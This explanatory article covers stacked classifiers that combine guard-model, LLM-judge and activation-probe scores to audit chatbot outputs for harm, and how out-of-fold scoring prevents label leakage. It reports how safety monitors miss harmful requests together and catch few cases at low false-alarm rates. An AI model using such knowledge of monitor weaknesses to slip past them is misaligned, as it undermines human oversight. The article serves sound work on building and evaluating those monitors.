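# Out-of-fold scores and data leakage in stacked classifiers that audit AI outputs

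## How second-stage classifiers check AI outputs

Developers and outside auditors need to know how often a language model produces harmful text, but there is too much text for people to read, so they leave most of the sorting to automatic classifiers. Because each classifier makes mistakes, a common next step is to train a *second-stage classifier*, which combines the scores that earlier classifiers gave an output into one verdict. The earlier classifiers are called *base models*, and together with the second-stage classifier they form a *stack*. Statisticians have known this technique as stacking since the early 1990s.

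A stacked classifier will appear more accurate in an audit than it is on new outputs if a base model was trained on the items that the auditor later uses to fit or test the second stage. The base model's scores for those items partly repeat their labels.

### A stack with three base models

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompt-response pairs from a chatbot. Human reviewers have labelled 200 of the responses harmful and 800 safe. The auditor wants to build on three base models to make a classifier that can sort the chatbot's future responses into the same two categories.

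A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It outputs a word, but a score is easy to extract. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) converts the model's logits (its raw outputs) for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens into a probability of harm.

Another checker is a language-model judge, which is a general-purpose model given written grading instructions. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) defines a judge as a function that turns a prompt and an answer into a score.

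The last is a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier. Its inputs are the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers the chatbot computes at its intermediate layers as it processes text. The chatbot computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors.

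The auditor downloads the guard model, writes instructions for the judge, and trains the probe on the labelled pairs. Every response now has three scores between 0 and 1: *g* from the guard model, *j* from the judge and *p* from the probe. The second stage is a logistic regression on them:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁·g + w₂·j + w₃·p

Fitting the regression means choosing the constant *b* and the three weights so that the predicted probabilities match the human labels as closely as possible. Suppose this gives b = −4, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 4 (all numbers in this example are invented). For a response with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, z = −4 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 3.2 = 1.3, so the probability of harm is 0.79. The guard model alone, with a cut-off at 0.5, would have let that response through.

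A weight is the change in the log-odds of harm when one score rises by one unit and the other two stay the same. If the probe's weight is 4, a rise of 0.1 in its score raises the log-odds by 0.4, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If the guard model and the judge nearly always agree, the regression may split the weight between them or give almost all of it to one, so a small weight is weak evidence that a base model is bad. The range of the scores also matters, because a probe whose scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 needs a large weight to have much effect.

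*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a simpler rule than the regression to combine yes-or-no verdicts from language-model judges. The rule counts each judge's right and wrong verdicts on labelled items, adds one to each count, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the judge's weight. A judge with 90 right and 10 wrong gets log(91/11), or about 2.1. A judge with two right and one wrong gets only 0.4, because three items are little evidence of its accuracy. The rule weights each judge separately, as if their errors were independent, whereas the regression fits all its weights together and can discount a base model that mostly repeats another.

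### Why auditors combine scores

Combining base models helps only if they err on different items. Lee and colleagues measured the possible gain from combining two sizes of the guard model Llama Guard 3 on the test part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts and responses. They used F1, which balances the share of flagged items that are truly harmful against the share of harmful items that the model flags; a perfect score is 1. The small model reached 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Switching to the large model only where it was right and the small one was wrong, which was 5% of items, would raise F1 to 0.81. Identifying exactly those items requires the labels, so 0.81 is a ceiling, and real combinations score lower.

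Base models of different kinds seem to share fewer errors. McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could lead to substantial harm. They averaged a probe's score with a language-model monitor's score on the cases where the probe was least certain. The average could beat either score alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found that the scores of a probe and a separate fine-tuned classifier were less correlated than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

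Two monitors can still miss many of the same harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed harmful requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Karne also found that pairs rarely beat the best single monitor at the same false alarm rate.

Learning the weights requires labels, which a plain average does not, but it can correct for scores that are high when the thing being detected is absent. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked language models ten narrow questions about pairs of sentences and used the answers as scores. The task was to detect pairs in which the second sentence does *not* follow from the first, so a high score on "the meaning follows" was evidence against a detection. In a plain average,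 the opposing scores cancelled out. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect, was .462, while a random ordering of that data would get at least .62. A logistic regression gave the reversed scores large negative weights and reached .912. Flipping those scores by hand before averaging recovered only part of the difference, so the unequal sizes of the weights mattered as well as their signs. The auditor would have the same problem with a judge told to grade how well a response *refuses* a harmful request.

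A learned combination does not always help, however. In the same experiments, the regression on the narrow questions ranked items better than the model's own stated confidence in only 4 of 25 pairings of model and dataset, and a regression on ten rewordings of the original question did so in 9. The gains came mostly from weak models. In each pairing, all ten scores came from one model, so they probably held less independent information than scores from a guard model, a judge and a probe would.

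Systems of this kind are already in use. Anthropic's safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, adds 0.55 times a probe's logit to 0.45 times a classifier's logit whenever the probe flags an exchange as suspicious. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the outputs of several harmful-content detectors and raised F1 from 86.7% for the best single detector to 87.7%. That gain comes from the best of the eleven combinations they tried, seven of which did worse than the best single detector. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the scores of a text classifier and an internal-state detector, plus the length of the recording, to catch words that a speech-recognition system has made up.

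### Judging the output, or judging the guard model

The regression above estimates whether a response is harmful. An auditor can also train a second stage to estimate whether the guard model's verdict on a response is wrong, and the inputs may be the same. Suppose the guard model passes 80 of the 200 harmful responses and flags 50 of the 800 safe ones. The second stage then learns to pick out the 130 wrong verdicts rather than the 200 harmful responses, and the auditor uses its output to decide which verdicts a person should recheck.

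Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a second-stage system for ten language-model judges that grade summaries and answers. For each judge, they trained a model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The router in *SafeRoute* predicts only when a small guard model is wrong and a large one is right. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a guard model's internal state to estimate when its verdict departs from the policy of the company that uses it.

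This second job looks harder. A good guard model makes fewer errors than there are harmful responses, so there are fewer examples to learn from. Lee and colleagues had so few positive cases that they generated paraphrases to get more. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) reports a discouraging result from question answering, where a logistic regression estimated which of several language models had answered correctly and the system used that model's answer. On questions where the models disagreed, this gave 54.7% accuracy for a group of smaller models, compared with 54.9% for pooling their answers and 89.6% for a perfect chooser. The regression tended to favour whichever model was strongest overall, which is little help on a particular question.

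### Splitting the data and measuring the errors

To learn how the stack will do on new responses, the auditor has to test it on pairs that were not used to build it, usually by splitting the data. With the 60-20-20 split that Li and colleagues used, 600 of the 1,000 pairs become *training data*, on which the auditor fits the models. Another 200 become *validation data*, for choosing between versions and settings. The last 200 are *test data*, which the auditor leaves alone until every choice is final. If each part has the same proportion of harmful responses, the test data contain 40 harmful responses and 160 safe ones.

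The regression gives each test response a probability, and the stack flags the response if that probability is above a *threshold* set by the auditor. At a threshold of 0.5, say, the stack flags 30 of the 40 harmful responses and 8 of the 160 safe ones. Its *miss rate*, the share of harmful responses that it passes, is 10 in 40, or 25%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of safe responses that it flags, is 8 in 160, or 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the misses to 4 (10%) and raise the false alarms to 24 (15%).

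*AUC* is the area under the curve that traces this trade-off across all thresholds, so it does not depend on the choice of any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test data contain 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one harmful and one safe response. If the harmful response scores higher in 5,888 of them, the AUC is 0.92.

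A classifier with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold an auditor needs. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe design averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test datasets, with the false alarm rate held to 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. An auditor who must keep false alarms that rare should report the miss rate at that threshold and treat the AUC as secondary.

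The test set also has only forty harmful responses, so a single extra miss raises the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points. *K-fold cross-validation* makes fuller use of the labels. The auditor divides the 1,000 pairs into K equal parts, or *folds*, which have 200 pairs each when K = 5. The auditor then fits a model on four folds (800 pairs), tests it on the fifth, and repeats the procedure until every fold has been the test set once. All 200 harmful responses then contribute to the estimate, each scored by a model fitted without it. The same procedure can produce the base-model scores used to train a second stage, and *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* does this with five folds.

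### What leakage is

*Leakage* occurs when a model is fitted or chosen using information that will not be available when the model is used. In a stack, it can be hard to notice. Suppose the auditor trains the probe on all 1,000 pairs, scores those same pairs, and only then makes the 600-200-200 split and fits the regression. A chatbot's activations can run to thousands of numbers per response, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually separate its training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The probe's scores are therefore near 1 for harmful responses and near 0 for safe ones in all three parts of the data, including the test data.

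The regression then puts nearly all its weight on the probe, and the test AUC is 0.99. On the chatbot's next thousand responses, the probe's scores no longer contain information leaked from the labels, and the AUC might drop to 0.85. The auditor's estimate is therefore wrong, and the stack is worse than one the same base models could have produced, because the regression gave almost no weight to the guard model and the judge.

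Overfitting differs from leakage. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. A probe trained on only the 600 training pairs would overfit too, with an AUC of perhaps 1.00 on those pairs and 0.85 on the test data, but the auditor could see that gap. Leakage into the test data hides the gap by inflating the test score.

A change in the data after deployment is a separate problem from leakage. Suppose a stack's AUC, measured without leakage, is 0.92 in January and falls to 0.80 by June because many users have started writing in a language that the labelled pairs barely covered. The January figure was correct for January's responses, unlike a leaky figure, which is already wrong when the auditor computes it. The remedy is to label newer responses.

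Leakage can also occur when test data is used to choose a setting, even if no base model was trained on the wrong items. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight between each pair of classifiers that minimised the attack success rate on the test set. This probably did little harm, because they tuned only one number per pair on about 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. Leakage would be a much greater concern if an auditor tried hundreds of combinations on 200 test pairs and reported the best one.

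## Out-of-fold scores: what they are and when they are needed

In the leaky stack described above, the auditor trained the probe on 1,000 labeled responses and then used its scores for those same responses. The simplest fix is to train the probe on some responses and score only the others, but that leaves fewer labels for each stage. Out-of-fold scores avoid this shortage. The auditor trains several copies of the probe, each on a different part of the data, and scores each response with a copy trained without that response's label.

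### The requirement

Each item's score passed to the second stage must come from a model fitted without that item's label. Sharmila and Tiwari (2026), in *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification*, define leakage-free stacking almost the same way, requiring that no base model use an item's label when producing any of that item's scores for the second stage.

A good score still correlates with the label, because harmful text differs from safe text and the model has learned the difference from other items. The rule only prohibits a response's label from affecting its own score through the model's parameters. This leakage is present if flipping one response's label and repeating the whole fit with the same random seed would change that response's score.

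For a linear model, the average size of that movement follows from a standard quantity, the *degrees of freedom*:

df = Σᵢ cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)) / σ²

Here yᵢ is the label of item i, f̂(xᵢ) is the fitted model's prediction for that item, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023) explain in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* that df equals the number of inputs in an ordinary least-squares regression. With d inputs and n items, df averages d/n per item. If a probe reads 400 activations and is fit by least squares to 800 responses, this average is 0.5, so changing a response's label from 0 to 1 raises that response's own score by 0.5 on average. A penalty on large weights, which many probes use, makes the figure smaller. The squared error on the training items is also too low, by 2σ²·df/n on average. If the noise in different labels is independent,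 the covariance is zero for a model fitted without yᵢ.

### The procedure

Call the labelled items (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. There are M base models and K folds. Write f_m^(−k) for base model m fitted on every fold except fold k, and k(i) for the fold that contains item i. The out-of-fold score of item i from base model m is then

s_im = f_m^(−k(i))(xᵢ)

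The auditor computes these scores and builds the stack as follows.

1. Set the test data aside before doing anything else.
2. Split the remaining N items at random into K folds, with about the same share of harmful items in each.
3. For each fold k, fit every base model on the other K − 1 folds.
4. Score the items in fold k with those models, and with no others.
5. Collect the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per base model, and add the labels.
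6. Fit the second stage on this table.
7. Refit each base model on all N items. These refitted models will score new outputs, and the second stage will combine their scores.

With 200 of the 1,000 chatbot responses set aside for testing, 800 remain. If K = 5, each fold has 160 responses and each copy of the probe trains on the other 640. All 800 responses go into the second stage's training table, and the final probe also trains on all 800.

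Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, say that stacking M base models with K folds takes M(K + 1) + 1 fits, which is 34 for three models and ten folds. The auditor needs only seven because the probe is the only base model to train: five fold models, one refit and one regression. Fine-tuning the guard model on the labelled responses too would add six training runs of a large language model, and the compute required might well be the deciding factor.

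### A base model that memorises

Suppose base model A has memorised its training data. It is right about every item it was trained on and about 60% of new items. Base model B is right 80% of the time on both. For simplicity, assume that half the items are harmful, both models output only 1 or 0, and their errors are independent and equally common on harmful and safe items.

If the auditor trains the second stage on in-sample scores, A's column in the table is identical to the labels. The regression can reproduce the labels with A alone, so it ignores B. On new outputs the stack is right 60% of the time, although B alone is right 80% of the time.

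With out-of-fold scores, A's column matches the labels in about 60% of rows and B's in 80%. The regression then gives A a weight of 0.81 and B a weight of 2.77, with a constant of −1.79. The stack now follows B whenever the two models disagree. This is the right policy because B alone is correct on 32% of items and A alone on only 12%. The stack's accuracy is 80%. A is still useful for estimating the probability of harm, which is 86% when both models flag a response and 73% when only B does.

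What the auditor reports depends on the test as well. The table gives all four combinations for this example.

| Second stage trained on | Tested on | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on new outputs | Reported AUC | AUC on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample scores | Items A was trained on | 100% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| In-sample scores | New items | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Out-of-fold scores | Items A was trained on | 80% | 80% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
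| Out-of-fold scores | New items | 80% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Leakage into the second stage's training data makes the classifier worse, lowering its accuracy by 20 points. An auditor who tests it on leak-free data will see 60% accuracy, notice that B alone does better, and look for the mistake. Leakage into the test data makes the reported accuracy false, and the auditor can't tell this from the results.

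The second harm can occur without the first. An auditor might build the out-of-fold table correctly, refit A on all the items, and then test the stack by running the refitted A on some of the same items. This doesn't affect the second stage, and in this example the reported accuracy is still correct because the stack's verdicts follow B. But the AUC is inflated from 0.83 to 0.96, because A's memorised answers move harmful items up the ranking and safe ones down. This is why the procedure starts by setting the test data aside. An auditor with too few labels to do that can use nested cross-validation, which rebuilds the entire stack for each test fold with that fold left out.

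### From Wolpert to the Super Learner

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced the method with folds of one item each. One of its first tests was to predict the sound of the middle letter in a string of seven consecutive letters of English text. Each of three base models received only one letter, the third, fourth or fifth. On 2,189 test cases, they were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, while the stack was right 88% of the time. Choosing the best base model by cross-validation would have given 69%. Wolpert designed the base models to hold different pieces of the evidence, so the result shows that stacking can combine such pieces. A guard model, a judge and a probe all work from the same response and overlap much more, so stacking them will probably gain less.

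Wolpert also used stacking to predict the errors of a single base model, as a second stage does when it looks for a guard model's wrong verdicts. The base model joined known points on a curve with straight lines. A second model learned from held-out points how far off those lines tended to be, and Wolpert subtracted half of its predicted error from each of the base model's guesses. Over 1,000 random cubic curves, the uncorrected model's squared error was on average 1.9 times the corrected model's.

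Out-of-fold scores do not protect against a badly chosen second stage. In Wolpert's example, a base model is right 70% of the time, and a second stage checks how often a given verdict was right among the labelled items and reverses it if most were wrong. With only three items, there is a 22% chance that most are errors, which makes the second stage reverse a verdict it should have kept. With 21 items, the chance is below 3%. Wolpert therefore recommended smooth second stages that draw on many items at once.

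Leo Breiman turned the idea into a practical method for regression in 1996. As Chen and colleagues recount, Breiman combined models of increasing complexity, such as one decision tree pruned to many different sizes. The largest tree, like the memorising model A, always fits its own training data best, so weights fitted in-sample all go to that tree, however badly it predicts new cases. Breiman fitted the weights to cross-validated predictions instead. He also required the weights to be non-negative, because the base predictions were so strongly correlated that unconstrained weights overfitted. In Breiman's experiments, the stack consistently had a lower squared error than the single model with the best cross-validation result, and the weights added up to about one even though the method didn't require it.

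Chen and colleagues proved versions of both findings for a variant that uses no folds. It fits the weights in-sample and adds a penalty based on the degrees of freedom, which cancels much of the advantage complex models get from being trained on the labels. The proof requires a nested sequence of least-squares models and a known noise level. The degrees of freedom are harder to count for a fine-tuned guard model, and using folds doesn't require counting them.

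Ting and Witten (1999) studied what makes stacking work for classification. They combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets, and compared the stack with whichever of the three did best in cross-validation. A linear regression on the base models' class probabilities beat that single model on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. On the largest dataset (20,000 items), it cut the error rate from 25.0% to 20.7%. Given only the predicted classes, the same regression did better than the single model on five datasets and worse on two. An auditor should therefore keep the guard model's probability of harm rather than reduce it to "safe" or "unsafe".

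Their results also support Wolpert's advice about the second stage. A decision tree trained on the same probabilities did worse than the best single model on seven of the ten datasets. Breiman's non-negative weights made almost no difference to classification accuracy, though they were easier to interpret. When the three base models were about equally good, a simple majority vote usually did nearly as well as the regression, with far less computation.

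The strongest general guarantee comes from van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, their name for a stack built by the procedure above. They compared the weights chosen from out-of-fold scores with the best weights anyone could have chosen, an "oracle" choice that requires knowing the true distribution of the data. Excess error here means squared error beyond that of a perfect predictor. For any δ above zero, they proved that

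excess error of the chosen weights ≤ (1 + δ) × excess error of the oracle weights + C(δ) · K log n / n

where both errors are averages over the folds and C(δ) is a constant that depends on δ. The last term shrinks as the number of items n grows, so with enough data the auditor loses almost nothing by having to estimate the weights. The theorem assumes bounded outcomes and items drawn independently from one source, which near-copies in the data would violate. It promises little about a stack built on a few hundred items, because the constant may be large. Ting and Witten's stack did poorly on two of their smallest datasets: on one with 214 items its error rate was 28.4%, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two other ways of combining many models.

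None of this measures how much worse an auditor performs when it uses in-sample scores. Sharmila and Tiwari never trained a leaky stack, although the title of their July 2026 paper suggests such a measurement. They compare leaky and leakage-free stacking only in a list of qualitative properties, such as "high risk" of leakage versus leakage "explicitly eliminated". Their experiments compare an out-of-fold stack with its two base models, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, on sorting malware into 16 classes.

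| Dataset | Neural network | Boosted trees | Out-of-fold stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.66% | 76.21% | 79.32% |
| Enlarged with synthetic samples | 71.82% | 79.32% | 81.74% |

The gains of 3.1 and 2.4 points over the boosted trees come from combining the two models. To measure the effect of leakage, Sharmila and Tiwari would have had to also train a second stage on in-sample scores from the same base models and test both stacks on the same held-out items. The effect would depend on how much the base models memorise. If a base model is about as accurate on its training data as on new data, in-sample scores do little harm.

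### Frozen models, prompted judges and single holdouts

A base model needs out-of-fold scores only if the auditor trains it on the audit labels. A guard model that the auditor downloads and uses unchanged doesn't need them, provided that its developers did not train it on the audit data. Each of its scores comes from a model fitted without that item's label, so cross-validation would produce the same scores. If the developers did train it on those items, folds cannot help, because the auditor cannot refit the model without them.

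Small adjustments to a frozen model do use the labels. For example, an auditor might fit a two-parameter curve to turn the guard model's raw scores into better probabilities. Strictly, the auditor should refit the curve for each fold. But with 800 items, the rough measure from earlier, df/n, is only 2/800, so skipping the refitting would make little difference.

A language-model judge has no parameters for the auditor to fit, but its prompt may contain labelled examples. If the response being scored is one of them, the judge can copy its label, and the score breaks the rule just as an in-sample score from the probe does. With eight fixed examples, the easiest solution is to drop those responses from the second stage's training table and from the test data. An auditor who needs to keep them can write a separate prompt for each fold, with examples only from the other folds. If a judge looks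 up the most similar labelled cases for each new response, the search has to exclude the response's own fold, or the most similar case will be the response itself.

The judge's instructions can carry label information too. An auditor who reads the judge's mistakes on the 800 responses and rewrites the instructions to correct them has fitted the prompt to those labels. A general clarification probably leaks very little, but a list of exceptions written to fix particular mistakes could leak a lot. Revising the prompt on a separate batch of responses is safer.

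Even careful implementations can leak held-out labels at this stage. Thapa, Katwal and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration*, built a stack of five neural networks that mark sand boils in photographs. (A sand boil is a small mound that forms where water seeping under a levee comes up through the ground.) They retrained any fold model that did too badly on its held-out fold, with up to four attempts, so the held-out labels influenced which model supplied the scores. The effect should be negligible, because the screen was coarse and meant to catch failed training runs. Training fifty probes per fold and keeping the one that scores best on the held-out items would have a larger effect.

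The auditor could have used a single holdout instead of folds. This is often called *blending*, although Chen and colleagues report that people in industry use the word for stacking in general. The auditor trains the base models on one part of the data, scores a second part, and fits the second stage on that second part. This meets the requirement with one fit per base model, but it leaves fewer labels for the second stage. If the auditor splits the 800 responses into 600 and 200, the second stage has 200 rows, about 40 of them harmful, instead of 800 rows with 160 harmful. That may be enough for a regression with three weights but not for anything more flexible. Blending makes most sense when labels are plentiful or a base model takes a lot of compute to train.

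A blend also needs a third part of the data for testing. Thapa and colleagues criticise their own group's earlier system, which combined several networks, because the group tuned the combination weights on the same images it then used to report the system's accuracy.

### The fold models are not the final models

Out-of-fold scores have a drawback that blending can avoid. The second stage learns from the fold models' scores, but after the refit it receives scores from different models, trained on more data. The final probe, trained on 800 responses, is probably somewhat better than the fold models trained on 640, so the regression may give its scores slightly too little weight. With K folds, the oracle guarantee of van der Laan and colleagues likewise applies to base models trained on a fraction 1 − 1/K of the data, and it extends to the refitted models only if K rises slowly as the dataset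 grows.

Wolpert had already warned that the gap can be serious for models that rely on an item's closest neighbours. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier judges a new response mainly by its similarity to one labelled response, r. When r was held out, the fold model had to judge it by another, less similar response. The second stage learned from that case, which may be a poor guide to how the final classifier performs on responses close to r. Wolpert suggested also giving the second stage information about the nearest labelled items, so that it could learn how the errors depend on them.

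Some systems skip the refit. *How It Works*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, describes keeping all K fold models and averaging their predictions on new data. This avoids a round of training but leaves a different mismatch, because the averaged predictions usually vary less than the single-model scores used to train the second stage. The averaged model must never supply scores for the second stage's training table either, because with five folds, four of the five models were trained on any given item.

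Thapa and colleagues also average their fold models, and they tested how much the mismatch matters. They had 199 training images and 46 test images, and measured *intersection over union*: the area marked by both the network and the human annotator, divided by the area marked by either. A perfect score is 1. They compared three ways of building the stack:

- With five folds, each fold model trained on 80% of the images.
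- With ten folds, each trained on 90%, which brought the fold models closer to the final ones.
- In the nested version, they trained five models inside the training data of each outer fold and averaged their predictions for the held-out images. The second stage therefore learned from averages, the same kind of score that it would receive in use.

| Design | Best single network | Plain average of the five networks | Stack |
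|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Ten folds | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Nested, five by five | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.691 |

Ten folds improved the stack and the best single network by about the same amount, so the gap remained. The nested version raised the stack from 0.681 to 0.691 and nearly closed the gap. This suggests that the mismatch had lowered the stack's score by about 0.01, although with 46 test images a difference that small could be chance. The stack still did not beat its best member. Thapa and colleagues attributed this to shared mistakes, as the networks' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.894. They tried eight kinds of second stage on the five-fold scores, and none beat the best single network. The tree-based ones overfitted and scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

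The mismatch probably matters most when the auditor chooses a threshold. A threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on out-of-fold scores may give 2% or 0.5% with the refitted probe, because the final scores can be more or less spread out. Using more folds helps because each copy trains on more of the data (95% with 20 folds), and this takes little extra compute for a linear probe. The auditor can also use the final models to score a separate batch of labelled responses that neither stage trained on, and set the threshold on those scores.

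## How out-of-fold scores can still reveal the labels

Out-of-fold scoring keeps a response's label from affecting that response's score, but the label still affects the scores of other responses. With five folds, each label helps train four of the five copies of the probe, and those four copies score the responses in the other four folds. When the auditor puts all the scores into one table, the labels can show up as a faint pattern in which harmful responses score slightly too low. A second stage can learn to treat these lowered scores as a sign of harm.

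In most stacks the pattern is too weak to matter. It gets stronger when few responses are harmful and a base model has little predictive skill, which can easily happen in an audit of a chatbot that mostly behaves well.

### A base model that knows only the base rate

Perlich and Świrszcz described the problem in *On Cross-Validation and Stacking* (2010). In the simplest case, the base model ignores the text and gives every response the same score, the share of harmful items in its training data, so it can't rank the responses.

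Suppose S of the N labelled responses are harmful, and the auditor uses *leave-one-out* cross-validation, in which each fold is a single response. If the held-out response is harmful, S − 1 harmful responses remain among the other N − 1. If it is safe, all S remain. The scores are therefore

harmful response: (S − 1) / (N − 1)

safe response: S / (N − 1)

With N = 100 and S = 10, every harmful response scores 9/99 = 0.0909 and every safe one scores 10/99 = 0.1010. The AUC is 0 because every safe response scores higher than every harmful one.

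A logistic regression trained on this column gives it a negative weight and separates the two classes perfectly. The auditor then refits the base model on all 100 responses, and the refitted model gives every new response a score of 0.1. The regression's cut-off is about 0.096, halfway between the two training values, so the stack classifies every new response as safe. Testing the regression on held-back rows of the same table wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those rows contain the same two values. The auditor would need to test the stack on responses that were in none of the folds.

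The two scores are only 0.01 apart, which gives some protection. With a common default penalty on large weights, the fitted weight is about −0.09. That ranks the table perfectly if this is the only column, but it would have little effect alongside a useful score. The protection disappears if the auditor first rescales each column to a standard deviation of 1, as many people do. The scores then become −3 for harmful responses and 0.33 for safe ones. A decision tree can separate the two labels without rescaling, using a single split at 0.096.

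### Ordinary folds and repeated runs

Larger folds weaken the pattern but don't remove it. Suppose 800 responses, 160 of them harmful, are split at random into five folds of 160 responses each. If one fold happens to contain 37 harmful responses, 123 are left for training, and every response in that fold scores 123/640 = 0.192. If another contains 27, 133 are left, and every response in it scores 0.208. Harmful responses are more common in the lower-scoring fold.

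This only affects the *pooled* AUC, which ranks the responses from all folds together. Within one fold the base-rate model gives every response the same score, so an AUC calculated fold by fold and then averaged is 0.5, as it should be. If each fold has several harmful responses, the pooled AUC of the base-rate model averages about

1/2 − (K − 1) / (2·√(π·K·S·(1 − S/N)))

This depends heavily on the number of harmful responses and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The table gives averages for 800 responses when the auditor doesn't balance the folds.

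| Harmful responses | Five folds | Ten folds | Leave-one-out | Five folds, average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.02 |

A second stage that reverses the score would turn 0.34 into an apparent 0.66.

In the last column, the auditor repeats the five-fold procedure with 20 random splits and averages each response's scores. Averaging normally makes scores more reliable, but here it exposes the labels, because over many splits a harmful response's average score approaches (S − 1)/(N − 1) and a safe one's approaches S/(N − 1). These are the leave-one-out values, whatever the number of folds. Averaging removes the random variation between splits that hides this gap in a single run.

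Perlich and Świrszcz noticed the problem when cross-validation gave surprisingly low AUCs on real data with very few positive examples. They then reproduced the reversal on random data, in which nothing predicted the labels.

As in the table, averaging repeated runs made the reversal worse. Perlich and Świrszcz warned against using cross-validation for stacking at all, because a second stage with negative weights could look almost perfect on random data.

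### How large the effect is with real models

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied how the same mechanism affects tests of a single model. They call it *distributional bias*. When the held-out label is high, the average label in the training data is low, and under leave-one-out the correlation between the two is exactly −1.

They first built a dummy model that outputs the negative of the training average. Under leave-one-out, it had an AUC of 1 on random labels. Its AUC still averaged 0.55 with 100 items per fold in datasets of 250 to 300 items. The AUC was higher when one class was rare. With four items per fold, it was 0.76 when the classes were equal in size and 0.88 when one made up 10% of the data.

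Nobody would deploy that model, but ordinary models partly resemble its opposite, because their predictions move toward the training average when the inputs are uninformative. On random data under leave-one-out, logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48. The regression's AUC ranged from 0 with the heaviest penalties on large weights to 0.48 with the lightest. This is a problem for probes, which often need a heavy penalty because they have more inputs than labelled examples.

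An auditor who uses leave-one-out to choose the penalty will also tend to choose one that is too weak. Austin and colleagues found this when predicting side effects of a cancer immunotherapy. Choosing the penalty in a separate inner loop didn't help when the outer test was still leave-one-out.

*Stratifying* the folds, which means giving each the same share of positive items, works if the positive items divide evenly among the folds. In the simulations with five items per fold, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.50 when 20% of the items were positive, which allows exactly one per fold. When 10% were positive, the AUC was below 0.45. An auditor with ten harmful responses can put two in each of five folds, and the base-rate model's AUC is then 0.5. With twelve, two folds have three harmful responses and the other three have two, which lowers the AUC to 0.45.

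Even when every fold has the same overall share of harmful responses, the problem can remain within a topic. Suppose 20 of the responses are about weapons, two of them harmful, and each of the five folds contains four of the 20. If the two harmful responses are in different folds, a base model that learns the rate of harm for each topic gives both of them a score of 1/16. It gives the same score to the six safe weapons responses in those folds, and 2/16 to the twelve in the other folds. The AUC within the topic is therefore 0.17.

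Austin and colleagues remedy the problem by rebalancing the training data. Each time they hold out an item, they also remove one random training item with the opposite label. In the example with 10 harmful responses among 100, every training set then has 9 harmful responses out of 98, so the base-rate model gives every response the same score. They prove that the training and test data then follow independent, identical distributions, so the correction can't inflate the result. They compared the two methods on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 items, and on published medical analyses.

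| Prediction task | AUC, leave-one-out | AUC, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| 49 public datasets (median) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Preterm birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Side effects of immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

The differences in the medical analyses are small, between 0.005 and 0.021. Those in the public datasets vary widely around their median. The two methods agreed where a model was nearly perfect. On several hard datasets, leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0, while no rebalanced result was below 0.4.

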